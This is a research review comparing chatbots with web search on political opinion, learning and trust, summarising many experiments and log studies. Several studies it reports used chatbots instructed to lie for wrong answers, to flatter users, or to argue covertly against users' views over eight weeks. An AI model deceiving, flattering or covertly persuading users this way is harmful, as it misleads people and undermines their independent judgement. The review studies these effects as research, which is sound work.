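People can ask one-sided questions and still read opposing views. Search users opened an average of 4.48 articles that supported their view and 3.28 that opposed it, so 58% of the articles that took a side supported their view. Chatbot users spent 117 seconds reading agreeing replies and 79 seconds reading opposing ones, so agreeing replies took up 60% of that time. Clicks and seconds aren't directly comparable, but the figures suggest that search users also favoured their own side when choosing what to open.

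Opinions barely changed in any group, and the groups' essays were equally one-sided. But the groups differed in how they rated two new articles, one from each side. On a five-point scale, search users agreed with the article on their own side 0.80 points more than with the opposing one. The gap was 1.79 points for people whose chatbot gave no links and 1.89 for people whose chatbot did. Sharma and colleagues interpret this as polarisation caused by the chatbot. However, the study had no comparison group that rated the articles without doing any research, so we can't tell whether the chatbot widened the gap or search narrowed it. Search users had just opened several full articles by the other side, which may have made another one easier to accept.

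### How follow-up questions can steer a conversation

People's messages to the chatbot were longer and more opinionated than their search queries. One participant called American college "disgusting overpriced and greedy" before asking whether that wasn't the real issue. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a chat feels like a social exchange, in which people express opinions and adapt to the other party.

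The wording of a question affects the answer. The study's chatbot looked for passages close in meaning to the question, so asking about a policy's benefits would tend to bring up passages about benefits, even from a balanced collection. Users can then pick their next topic from the reply. A user who reads about three benefits and two objections can ask for more about one benefit, and the next reply builds on that exchange. Each step is reasonable, but the objections can drop out of the conversation.

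This explanation is plausible, but Sharma and colleagues gave each session a single score, so their experiment doesn't show whether people's questions became more one-sided as the session went on.

A chatbot can also carry information from one session to another. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) points out that ChatGPT may remember where a user works and use that information when the user later asks whom to vote for. Audits that use fresh accounts would not detect this.

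### A chatbot that takes sides

Sharma and colleagues then gave 148 more people a version of the chatbot biased either towards or against their stated opinion. It drew only on neutral documents and documents supporting its assigned side. The neutral column below combines the two groups of chatbot users from the first experiment.

| Average | Web search | Neutral chatbot | Agreeing chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
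|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided querying | 1.5% | 15.6% | 42.9% | 12.3% |
| Shift towards own side, on a six-point scale | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| One-sidedness of essay | 35.4% | 34.8% | 51.7% | 15.6% |
| Extra agreement with article on own side | 0.80 | 1.84 | 2.44 | 1.51 |

The agreeing chatbot made people's questions much more one-sided. Its effect on their opinions was much less certain (p = 0.053 compared with the neutral chatbot). People who used the opposing chatbot wrote more balanced essays, but their questions were about as one-sided as those of people who used the neutral chatbot.

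Users noticed bias when the chatbot opposed their views, but they did not rate a chatbot that agreed with them as significantly more biased than a neutral one (p = 0.13). Bias is therefore harder to guard against when the chatbot agrees with the user, because a user who sees no bias has little reason to look for opposing views.

Another experiment found no sign that an agreeing chatbot strengthens opinions. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, people talked with a chatbot instructed to strengthen their political views, weaken them or discuss something else. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days. The experiment had no search group, and it measured confidence in a view, whereas Sharma and colleagues measured its direction. Still, the evidence that chatbots invite one-sided questions is stronger than the evidence that they harden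 opinions.

The result may also depend on the product. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* found that AI search tools vary substantially in the diversity of their sources. In the GPT-5 mini experiment by Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, chatbot and search users gained roughly the same number of new arguments on familiar debates.

### Political knowledge after chatting or searching

The largest direct comparison of political learning is *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the study, 1,147 people in the UK rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid policy on a seven-point scale. The true statements came from think tanks with different political leanings.

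Participants then researched two of the four subjects, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The other two subjects showed how much ratings changed without research. Of the participants, 563 used internet search without AI features and 584 used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model.

Both groups became slightly better informed. On a seven-point scale, chatbot users' agreement rose by 0.13 points for true statements and fell by 0.18 for false ones. Search users' agreement rose by 0.08 for true statements and fell by 0.10 for false ones. The difference between the tools could be due to chance. Chatbot users spent about 18 minutes on their research and search users about 20.

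The institute (AISI) says knowledge increased "to almost exactly the same extent" with both tools. That fits the averages, but the trial doesn't establish that the tools are equivalent. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of up to 0.05 in their statistical model would be negligible, and the plausible range for the difference was −0.09 to 0.13. By my calculation from the model's average learning effect of 0.26, chatbot users could have learned anywhere from about 30% less than search users to two-thirds more.

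The trial found no sign that people's political views moved differently with the two tools. Doing research made both groups agree somewhat more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones. The trial also found no difference in "extremism", but it measured this by counting how often people crossed the middle of the scale. This measure misses shifts from mild to strong agreement, so the result doesn't contradict the polarisation that Sharma and colleagues describe.

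A separate trial with 1,711 people compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions instructed to persuade or flatter. The flattering version supported whatever the user already believed, and the persuasive one argued for a side chosen at random. Neither changed belief in true and false statements more than ordinary GPT-4o did. This trial had no search group. Because the persuasive version argued for random sides, shifts towards and away from a statement could also have cancelled out in the averages.

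Other comparisons also give little reason to think chatbots leave people less informed about politics:

- Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, randomly assigned people in two US survey experiments to ChatGPT, Google or no help. On crime rates and vaccine safety, ChatGPT users learned more than people without help, and their learning and confidence were similar to those of Google users.
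- Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters either a chatbot with access to the official voter guide or an ordinary digital guide before the November 2024 referendums. The chatbot improved answers to in-depth questions and reduced overconfidence. It had a reliable source to work from, which a general chatbot may not.

Users can still become more confident without learning more. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analysed 397 political conversations with a tutoring chatbot running on Llama 3.1. When more of the chatbot's text was explanation, users' confidence tended to rise, and part of this link did not depend on how much they reflected on the explanations. Their knowledge rose only to the extent that they engaged with the explanations in their own messages. These findings are associations, because the study did not vary the explanations at random, and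 it had no search group for comparison.

### AI summaries that favour one side

Search users can see a one-sided AI answer without asking for one. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary. Others had one at the top or in the middle that stressed either benefits or harms.

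The table shows how far each kind of summary moved people's views compared with no summary. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary. Positive numbers mean views became more favourable.

| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | +0.09 | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | +0.04 | −0.23 |

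Both kinds of summary shifted attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only the summaries of harms clearly changed intentions and policy support, although the difference between the two kinds' effects could be due to chance. Placing the summary at the top had a small extra effect on attitudes and no detectable effect on intentions or policy support.

The summaries had larger effects on people with more general trust in AI, though not on every measure. Among these people, summaries of benefits had more effect on attitudes and intentions, and summaries of harms had more effect on intentions and policy support. Summaries of benefits also had more influence on people who knew less about the issue.

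The experiment shows that adding a one-sided summary can shift people's opinions, but not whether AI authorship matters, because no group saw the same text presented as an ordinary search result. Participants also looked at a prepared page instead of searching, and real summaries may present both sides.

Accurate text that isn't intended to persuade can also have this effect. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which chatbots' history summaries subtly shifted readers' political opinions, even when the facts were accurate and the questions neutral. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, a chatbot that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade changed beliefs about as much as one told to persuade. Moving towards the view a tool presents can therefore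 be part of learning from it, but it is a problem when the tool is wrong or leaves out facts that would have changed the person's mind.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A single page or conversation may matter less than small nudges repeated over months. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

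Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they put people into persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on them in ordinary life.

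The effect is most likely small because chatbots have few opportunities to influence users' beliefs. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of users' messages in political conversations. Someone who wants help with a tax form gives a chatbot little chance to argue about tax policy, and a particular policy may not come up for many weeks.

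Secrecy alone probably doesn't explain it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found that telling people that a chatbot intends to persuade them makes it less persuasive, so hiding that intent should help, all else being equal. But here the chatbot that hid its intent also had to wait for an opening, so it couldn't make its case as fully as one that argued openly from the start.

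The result is good evidence that repeated use does not always lead to a large change of opinion. However, the experiment tested only one policy and a chatbot that opposed its users. Eight weeks with a chatbot that agreed with them, or that discussed subjects on which they had no firm opinion, might have a different effect. The experiment also had no search group, so it can't show whether eight weeks of reading web pages would have changed their views more.

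Even a shift of one percentage point would be 10,000 people in every million users, which could decide a close vote if a widely used chatbot pushed everyone the same way. In this experiment, however, the chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so shifts in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

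## Whether people learn to distrust a chatbot that is often wrong

People who use a chatbot regularly have many chances to notice its mistakes and learn to rely on it less, which would protect them from later errors. Researchers have tested whether this happens by giving people a series of questions with the same adviser and varying how often the adviser is right. Most of these experiments took place in a single sitting and none had a web search group, so they show how reliance on a chatbot changes from one question to the next, but not whether search users learn faster.

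### Five conversations with the same adviser

The most thorough test is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. In one question, they had to say whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a canoe floating in the pool and puts it in the water. It falls, but only 19% of students in a trial run got this right. Those students averaged 47% accuracy overall, slightly worse than guessing.

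Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" in a chat window, for up to five minutes per question, and answered again after each conversation. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Participants didn't know about these instructions, but they read a warning that the advisor might not always be correct.

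In the first four conversations, the adviser established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched.

Some people would have switched anyway because their first answer was a guess. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence. The formula treats 0% confidence as a pure guess, which gives a 50% chance of switching. The chance falls to 40% for someone who is 20% confident and to 2.5% for someone who is 95% confident. But on a question with two answers, some people may have used 50% to mean a pure guess, and for them the formula gives 25% when it should give 50%.

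### When people see the correct answers

In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students at a US university saw the correct answer after each conversation. For the first four questions, the researchers picked the two right answers and the two wrong answers that each student had been most sure of. The final question was one the student had been very unsure about, so the chance baseline averaged 40%.

| Adviser's record | Won over on first question | Won over on fourth question | Won over on final question |
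|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Never right | 56% | 35% | 61% |

The table covers only questions on which the adviser disagreed with the student. Students learned from the feedback, since the adviser that was always right became more persuasive over the first four questions and the other two became less persuasive. Students were 91% confident on average in their answers to those four questions but only 21% confident about the last, so they had less reason to keep their own answer. The higher figures for the final question therefore don't mean that trust recovered.

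On the final question, the difference between the group whose adviser was always right and the group whose adviser was never right is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller differences between the middle group and the groups on either side of it could be.

Most worryingly, 61% of these students still accepted the adviser's answer on a question they knew little about, even though they had seen it fail four times out of four and rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. That is significantly above the 40% baseline, but it comes from only 36 students and is not clearly above the 50% expected if they had all been guessing.

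Following the adviser did not lower these students' accuracy much, because it was right about half the time on the final question regardless of its earlier record. But it did worsen their calibration. Across all three groups, accuracy on the final question went from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it, while average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

### When nobody tells them

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. On the final question, the adviser persuaded 90% of students if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time and 89% if it had never been right. The share it persuaded didn't change systematically over the earlier questions either.

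The students could sometimes resist a false argument. On the first four questions, where they felt sure of their answers, the adviser that was always right won 83% of disagreements and the one that was never right won 53%. Students also rated the adviser that was always right as making fewer mistakes. But this did not make them any more resistant to the bad adviser on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

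The design also removed a clue that people normally have, which is that an adviser who keeps contradicting what they know well is probably a poor one. Every adviser agreed with two answers the student was sure of and disagreed with two others. The good adviser agreed with the right answers and the bad one with the wrong answers, but a student without feedback couldn't tell which were which. Earlier experiments on advice, which Jones and colleagues discuss, found that people could sometimes judge an adviser's quality without feedback. Experiment 2 may therefore understate how well people judge advisers on subjects they know something about.

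### A conversation compared with a bare hint

Experiments 1 and 2 tested different students at different times, so something other than feedback might have caused the difference. Experiment 3 therefore randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. The adviser was either always right or never right on the first four questions. Half the students chatted with it, and the others saw only a one-line hint giving its answer without reasons.

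The final question was also much harder for the adviser. Of the questions the student had answered correctly, it was the one they were most confident about, at 95% on average, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. The chance baseline was under 3%.

| Gave up their correct answer | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had never been right |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
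| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

The abstract's wording suggests that the figures for conversations summarise all four experiments, but they come only from this one. With feedback, people were much less willing to follow an adviser that had always been wrong. Without it, nearly half gave up a correct answer they were sure of after talking to an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row. The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

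Conversations were more persuasive than hints overall (42% against 17%). However, a good record helped hints too, and by the researchers' main measure, it helped them at least as much as it helped conversations. This suggests that people were mostly learning whether the adviser's answer was a good clue, and that they didn't need a rapport with the chatbot for its record to matter.

One advantage of talking with the chatbot over reading a hint was that students were persuaded more often by true claims than by false ones. On the early questions without feedback, the chatbot persuaded 81% of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. True and false hints persuaded students about as often as each other (25% and 32%). A conversation gives people a chance to find the weak points in a false argument, at least when they already have a firm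 view.

### AI advisers and human advisers

Experiment 4 used OpenAI's newer GPT-5 and people recruited online in the United States. Some acted as advisers, and the other 263 answered the questions and saw the correct answers after each conversation. They weren't told whether their adviser was a person or an AI, though 94% of those with an AI adviser guessed correctly. They were about 90% confident in their original answers to both the early and the final questions, which makes the two sets of questions easier to compare than in the earlier experiments.

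| Won over when the adviser disagreed | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 83% | 50% |
| Final question, adviser always right before | 90% | 51% |
| Final question, adviser right half the time before | 55% | 45% |

A good record made a large difference for the AI but no clear difference for human advisers. The abstract also compares the two, giving 83% for AI and 65% for humans. Those figures cover every question in this experiment, including those on which the adviser agreed with the person from the start, so they don't measure how often advisers changed people's minds.

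The human advisers in the experiment were ordinary participants, so it doesn't show that people trust a chatbot more than a human expert. The advisers argued for whichever answer the researchers gave them, which was the opposite of their own answer 48% of the time. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. People may not give an adviser much credit for a right answer supported by a silly reason.

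Across the first three experiments, people who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves more knowledgeable about the subject were not. In all four experiments combined, chatbots that flattered the person in their first message had about 2.5 times the odds of success. The researchers didn't vary flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference, but the result fits the experiment by Yazan and colleagues in which people agreed more with a warm chatbot's wrong answers.

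### Why reliance starts high

Jones and colleagues found that the chatbot was highly persuasive from the first question and lost influence only when feedback exposed its errors. They had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on it more as it proved itself. In Experiment 4, the chatbot that was always right won 83% of disagreements on the first question and 90% on the last, a rise that could be due to chance. In Warren and colleagues' study of screenshots of chatbot answers, trust similarly fell much more after people learned that an answer was wrong than it rose after they learned that one was right.

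"Trust" may be the wrong word for this high starting point, since the experiments measured behavior. In Experiment 3, hints persuaded only about 30% of students on the first question, while conversations persuaded 59% to 74%. If students had trusted anything an AI told them, the hints should have done better, so much of the early success must have come from the arguments.

The claim that trust is "lost rather than gained" is also too strong. In Experiment 3, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 67% of students who received feedback and 38% of those who didn't. It behaved the same way in both groups, but only students with feedback knew it had been right. Jones and colleagues don't report a separate test of this difference, but with roughly 50 students in each group, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

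The comparison in Experiment 4 also made a rise harder to detect, because the AI usually argued for the truth on the first question, which made it more persuasive, but did so only half the time on the last. When the researchers compared questions with the same mix of true and false answers, a good record raised the AI's success from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041), although another method of comparison gave a less certain result (p = 0.098).

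More precisely, people with little idea of the answer rely on a chatbot almost as much as they can from the start, so only evidence of its errors can change their behaviour much. People who are sure of their own answer rely on it less, and a confirmed record of success can persuade some of them to rely on it more.

### How far the results apply to ordinary chatbots

An ordinary chatbot makes mistakes by accident and has no instruction to defend them, so it may give in when a user objects. Even the chatbots in these experiments, which were instructed to persuade, abandoned a false answer in 11% of the conversations in which the participant had originally disagreed with it. When they gave in on any answer, they rarely persuaded anyone. Only GPT-4.5 ever gave in. Without the instructions to persuade, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would probably both have given in more often.

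Current chatbots are also right much more often than the bad advisers in these experiments, so even with perfect feedback, users might see no errors in a run of four questions. The experiments show whether people respond to obvious unreliability, but not whether they would notice that an otherwise good chatbot is unreliable on one subject.

Everyone in Experiment 4 received feedback, so the evidence that people need it comes entirely from students at one university. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and conversations in Experiment 1 lasted only 1.2 minutes on average. People with money or their health at stake might check an argument more carefully, though they might also find it harder to judge.

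### Learning from errors that people catch themselves

One experiment gives some reason for optimism. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), paid participants took a ten-question quiz with a reward for correct answers. On each question, an adviser argued for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. The adviser was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned money for being persuasive.

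Claude was at first about 13 percentage points more persuasive than human advisers, but its success fell by about one point with each question, while theirs stayed flat. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues also looked at people who remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. They went along with Claude 72.6% of the time before this happened and 60.5% afterwards. There was no significant change when a human adviser had argued for the wrong answer.

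This seems to conflict with Experiment 2, where resisting a false argument didn't make people warier later. The quiz takers had money at stake and twice as many questions, and they knew that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful". Any of these differences could have made them more alert. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the drop was slow, at about one point per question. At the tenth question, Claude was still slightly more persuasive than the human advisers.

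Surveys suggest that noticing a chatbot's errors in everyday use lowers some people's trust but not others'. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* asked German-speaking users open questions about their experience of ChatGPT between December 2024 and January 2025. About two-thirds had noticed it making things up. When asked how such errors affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight fall and 31% a large one.

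Some people who reported "no change" had been sceptical from the beginning, and others hadn't noticed any errors. One user trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake wouldn't matter, but only "70-80%" when the answer had to be correct. Some of the large falls in trust probably happened during the survey, which showed people an example of a false answer. One person wrote that the example made them feel insecure about every answer AI had ever given them. These accounts show how people think about errors, but not whether they followed fewer wrong answers afterwards.

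### How much one error changes what people expect

Feedback may change people's expectations more slowly than it should. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each of 30 trials, they chose whether to let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

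The researchers compared these estimates with a standard rule for learning from evidence, which updates the estimate after each success or failure. Suppose someone starts out expecting the AI to be right 70% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers. After one mistake, the rule lowers the estimate to (10 × 0.70 + 0)/(10 + 1), or about 64%. On average, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule would, so this person would have gone from 70% to about 67%.

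A second analysis of the same data, *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), found that this average combines two different responses. In 67.3% of trials, people didn't change their estimate at all. When they did, the change was close to what it should be under the rule. They were more likely to change it when the result surprised them. Someone's stated trust may therefore stay the same through several errors and then drop suddenly, although Biswas and colleagues caution that an unchanged number could also come from rounding or a change too small to report.

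People also carried expectations between tasks. If someone's estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next was about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh as rational, which is debatable, since a tool's performance on one task is usually some evidence of how it will perform on another. But carrying expectations over can mislead people when a chatbot's accuracy varies between subjects. Someone who has seen it write excellent emails may expect too much when asking about medicine.

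In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), telling people how accurate an AI was brought some of their beliefs about it closer to the truth but hardly changed how they used its advice. People may need to see the AI make a mistake on a question they have just answered before they rely on it differently.

### Feedback and payment for correct answers

In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, published in January 2026, Shaw and Nave tested the effect of feedback on people who could consult or ignore a chatbot. Participants attempted seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, and the researchers had it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one.

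In their first experiment, which had 359 participants, people who consulted the chatbot followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with access to the chatbot were more confident overall than those without it (77% against 65%), and their confidence didn't fall significantly when it gave them more wrong answers. As in Jones and colleagues' second experiment, people showed little sign of learning from the errors.

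A later experiment with 450 people gave half of them a 20-cent bonus for correct answers and immediate feedback on each answer. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the share of wrong advice people rejected from 20% to 42%. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) rightly describes these people as "far more likely" to override wrong advice, but they still followed most of it.

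Because the same people got both the bonus and the feedback, the experiment can't show which of them helped. Another study suggests that money has a limited effect. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people answered questions with help from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that usually got them wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that payment for accuracy raised the share of correct answers from 9% to 16%, while people without AI got 27% right. Payment also raised the share of answers in which people admitted they didn't know from 3% to 8%, compared with 44% for people without AI. The two studies used different questions and models, so this is only weak evidence that feedback helped more than the bonus in Shaw and Nave's experiment.

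A display could warn people about a chatbot's behaviour before they see its mistakes. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, showed some of their 246 participants measurements from inside a small language model while they chatted with it. This helped people predict how the chatbot would behave and made them less overconfident about their predictions. But the measurements covered traits such as empathy and flattery, not factual accuracy, so participants couldn't use them to identify wrong answers.

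### Whether a web search can supply the missing feedback

Participants in these experiments got immediate, reliable feedback without asking for it, which seldom happens in everyday life. Someone who follows a chatbot's career advice may wait years for the result and still not know whether the advice caused it. For many questions, a web search is the closest available substitute for such feedback. Jones and colleagues told participants not to use outside sources, so any conclusion about search is an inference from other studies.

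Search can help only if people use it and it leads them to the right answer. Many participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment never opened an ordinary web page. Search also seems to have helped less with the questions in that experiment than with those in Nahar and colleagues' study, where most results included a correct answer. People in Jones and colleagues' experiments had no reason to doubt the feedback, but someone who finds a page that contradicts the chatbot has to decide which to believe.

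For people to learn to distrust a chatbot, finding an error must also make them more careful with its next answer. Møller and colleagues' video experiment offers some evidence that it can, since a minority of participants checked more once the assistant began giving false answers.

Search is therefore likely to work best as feedback for questions with settled, easily found answers, such as the date of an event, and worst when sources conflict or the chatbot's answer sounds so plausible that people don't check it. A direct test could repeat Jones and colleagues' procedure with three groups: one that sees the correct answers, one that can search the web after each conversation, and one that gets neither. If the search group became as wary of the bad adviser as the group shown the correct answers, ordinary checking would protect people much better than the current evidence suggests.

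## What changes over weeks and months of use

People can become warier of a bad chatbot in one sitting if someone shows them the correct answers. They seldom get such feedback in ordinary use, but over weeks they form habits and decide what each tool is good for. The evidence comes from a month-long study, browsing records, a two-week field experiment and interviews. The month-long study and the interviews had no web search group, and the browsing records show what people chose to do with both tools.

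### A month of judging news with a chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested whether discussing news with a chatbot teaches people to spot fakes on their own. The study ran in 2025 and recruited 105 adults in the US and UK, 67 of whom completed all three sessions (at the start, after two weeks and after four) and passed the attention checks. It had neither a web search group nor a group that did the same task without AI.

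In each session, participants first judged four news headlines with pictures alone, two of them real and two AI-generated fakes. They then discussed the same items with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search Google and had instructions to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged new items alone. The researchers started with 55 items and removed the six that the chatbot got wrong in a trial, so it should have been right about every item it discussed.

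Accuracy on the discussed items rose by 22 percentage points in the first sitting, 15 in the second and 26 in the third. People who started out wrong changed their answer in 81% of conversations, and people who started out right kept theirs in 99%. The chatbot was always right, so the only possible mistake was underreliance, which occurred in the other 19% of conversations with people who started out wrong. The study therefore can't show how people would have treated the chatbot's errors.

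The benefit did not carry over to new items. At the end of the last session, people's unaided accuracy was 15.3 points lower than at the end of the first. Almost all of the drop was on fake news, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real news hardly changed.

Rani and colleagues warn that AI may damage people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term. A better test of this in their data is how accurate people were at the start of each sitting, before any help. That accuracy was 6.8 points lower in the fourth week than at the beginning, but the difference could be due to chance, with a plausible range from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 2. Tiredness may explain part of the larger drop at the end of the sittings, since those judgements came after four conversations. Participants also saw different items each time, so a harder set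 of fakes in the last sitting could be mistaken for a loss of skill. It is more certain that a month of conversations with an accurate chatbot did not make people noticeably better at judging news without it.

The researchers also looked for growing dependence in what people typed, counting phrases such as "you're right" as agreement and "I think" as independent reasoning. Agreement with the chatbot rose from 23.0% to 28.5% over the month (the paper also gives the starting figure as 20.9%), while independent reasoning stayed near 7%. Agreeing more often with a chatbot that is always right may simply mean that people had learned it was reliable. Questioning of the chatbot went from 12.8% in the first sitting to 17.7% in the second and 15.6% in the third, although the paper describes it as declining over time.

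Participants described different changes. Rani and colleagues put 27% of them in a group that began sceptical and came to feel the AI was teaching them, 21% in a group that became dependent on it, and 12% in a group that grew more sceptical. These categories are rough. Rani and colleagues use one participant's remark about being "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

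The chatbot's teaching style may have mattered. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be slightly worse at spotting fakes while talking to it, but better afterwards. This fits the finding that students learned more from a chatbot that gave hints than from one that gave answers. But the researchers tested many conversational strategies on a small sample, and the link between guiding questions and later performance was only just significant (p = 0.047).

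### Individual habits change less than the averages

Heavy users trusted ChatGPT more in the survey by Yazan and colleagues, and *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found the same among university students. The students who better understood how language models work trusted it less. Neither survey can show whether the trust or the use came first.

Logs that follow the same people over time can show whether heavy users differed from light users from the start. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) analysed 812,650 conversations that 11,905 apparently new users had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. The most active users wrote more complex messages and used the chatbot more for professional work, and they already behaved differently from light users in their earliest conversations.

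Over the six months, simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49% of Copilot tasks, while more complex research rose from 13% to 19%. Most of the overall trend came from new users who arrived with different habits. Individual users' messages became only 6% to 10% more complex, about a third of the change across all users. The range of purposes individuals used the chatbot for also narrowed by about 10% to 30%.

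These logs don't measure trust or checking, and individual users can change in opposite directions without the average showing it. The logs still give a reason to be cautious about yearly surveys. If average trust in chatbots rises from one year to the next, existing users may have become more trusting, or more trusting people may have started using chatbots.

### What people do after adopting a chatbot

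In a preliminary draft, *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) studied how people's browsing changed when they took up chatbots. From a large US panel run by Comscore, they identified 4,394 people who began using a chatbot between August 2023 and January 2024 and kept using it for at least three weeks in a row.

People visited more distinct websites each week after they adopted a chatbot. The increase shrank over the following twelve weeks but did not disappear. Their use of search engines also rose at first and then declined, though the later estimates are too noisy to show whether it ended above or below its starting point.

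The researchers relied mainly on more detailed records from 308 people who had installed tracking software in Chrome, in a study that began in May 2025. They divided browsing into periods separated by breaks of more than 30 minutes. Even among chatbot users, only about 8% of these periods included a chatbot, and most of those also included a search engine. People visited an average of 20.8 websites in periods when they used both tools, compared with 17.1 when they used search alone and about six when they used a chatbot alone.

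Much of that difference reflects how long people were online. Gholami and colleagues compared periods from the same person and adjusted for their length. In this comparison, people visited about two more websites when they used both tools than when they used only search. The number of websites no longer differed detectably between periods with only a chatbot and periods with only search.

When people switched between web search and the chatbot and did not switch back, 60% of the switches were from search to the chatbot. In those cases, people did not use search to check the chatbot's final answer, so using both tools doesn't necessarily mean checking one against the other.

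In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) used Comscore desktop data from October 2024 to July 2025 to compare households that started using ChatGPT with households that started later. Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose in the week of adoption and the next three weeks, then fell. Between 20 and 30 weeks after adoption, searches were about 39% below their earlier average. Gholami and colleagues' estimates stop after twelve weeks, which may explain why they saw no clear long-term fall.

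The early rise could mean that people were checking ChatGPT's answers, or that they had started using ChatGPT because of a new project, such as looking for a job, which required more searching anyway. The later fall could mean that people checked less, or that they stopped using Google for things ChatGPT did better, such as rewording an email.

Shi and colleagues therefore also studied a change that households did not choose. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT's web search available to people without an account. The researchers compared households that had been using ChatGPT without an account with those that had been using Google's Gemini. ChatGPT use rose in the first group, but there was no detectable change overall in how much that group used ordinary search engines. Among households that had searched relatively little before, weekly searches fell by 3.71, or about 36%. Apparently,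 a chatbot with web search can replace ordinary searching for some people without much changing the habits of others.

The two studies report very different rates of chatbot users going on to other websites, and most of the gap probably comes from how they count visits. Gholami and colleagues counted any website the person visited within five minutes of a query, however they got there. They report that about 70% of chatbot queries were followed by a visit to an outside website, compared with 64% of the same users' searches. Shi and colleagues counted only visits that came from ChatGPT itself, and report that 5.4% of ChatGPT conversations led to one, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search and so may offer no links to open.

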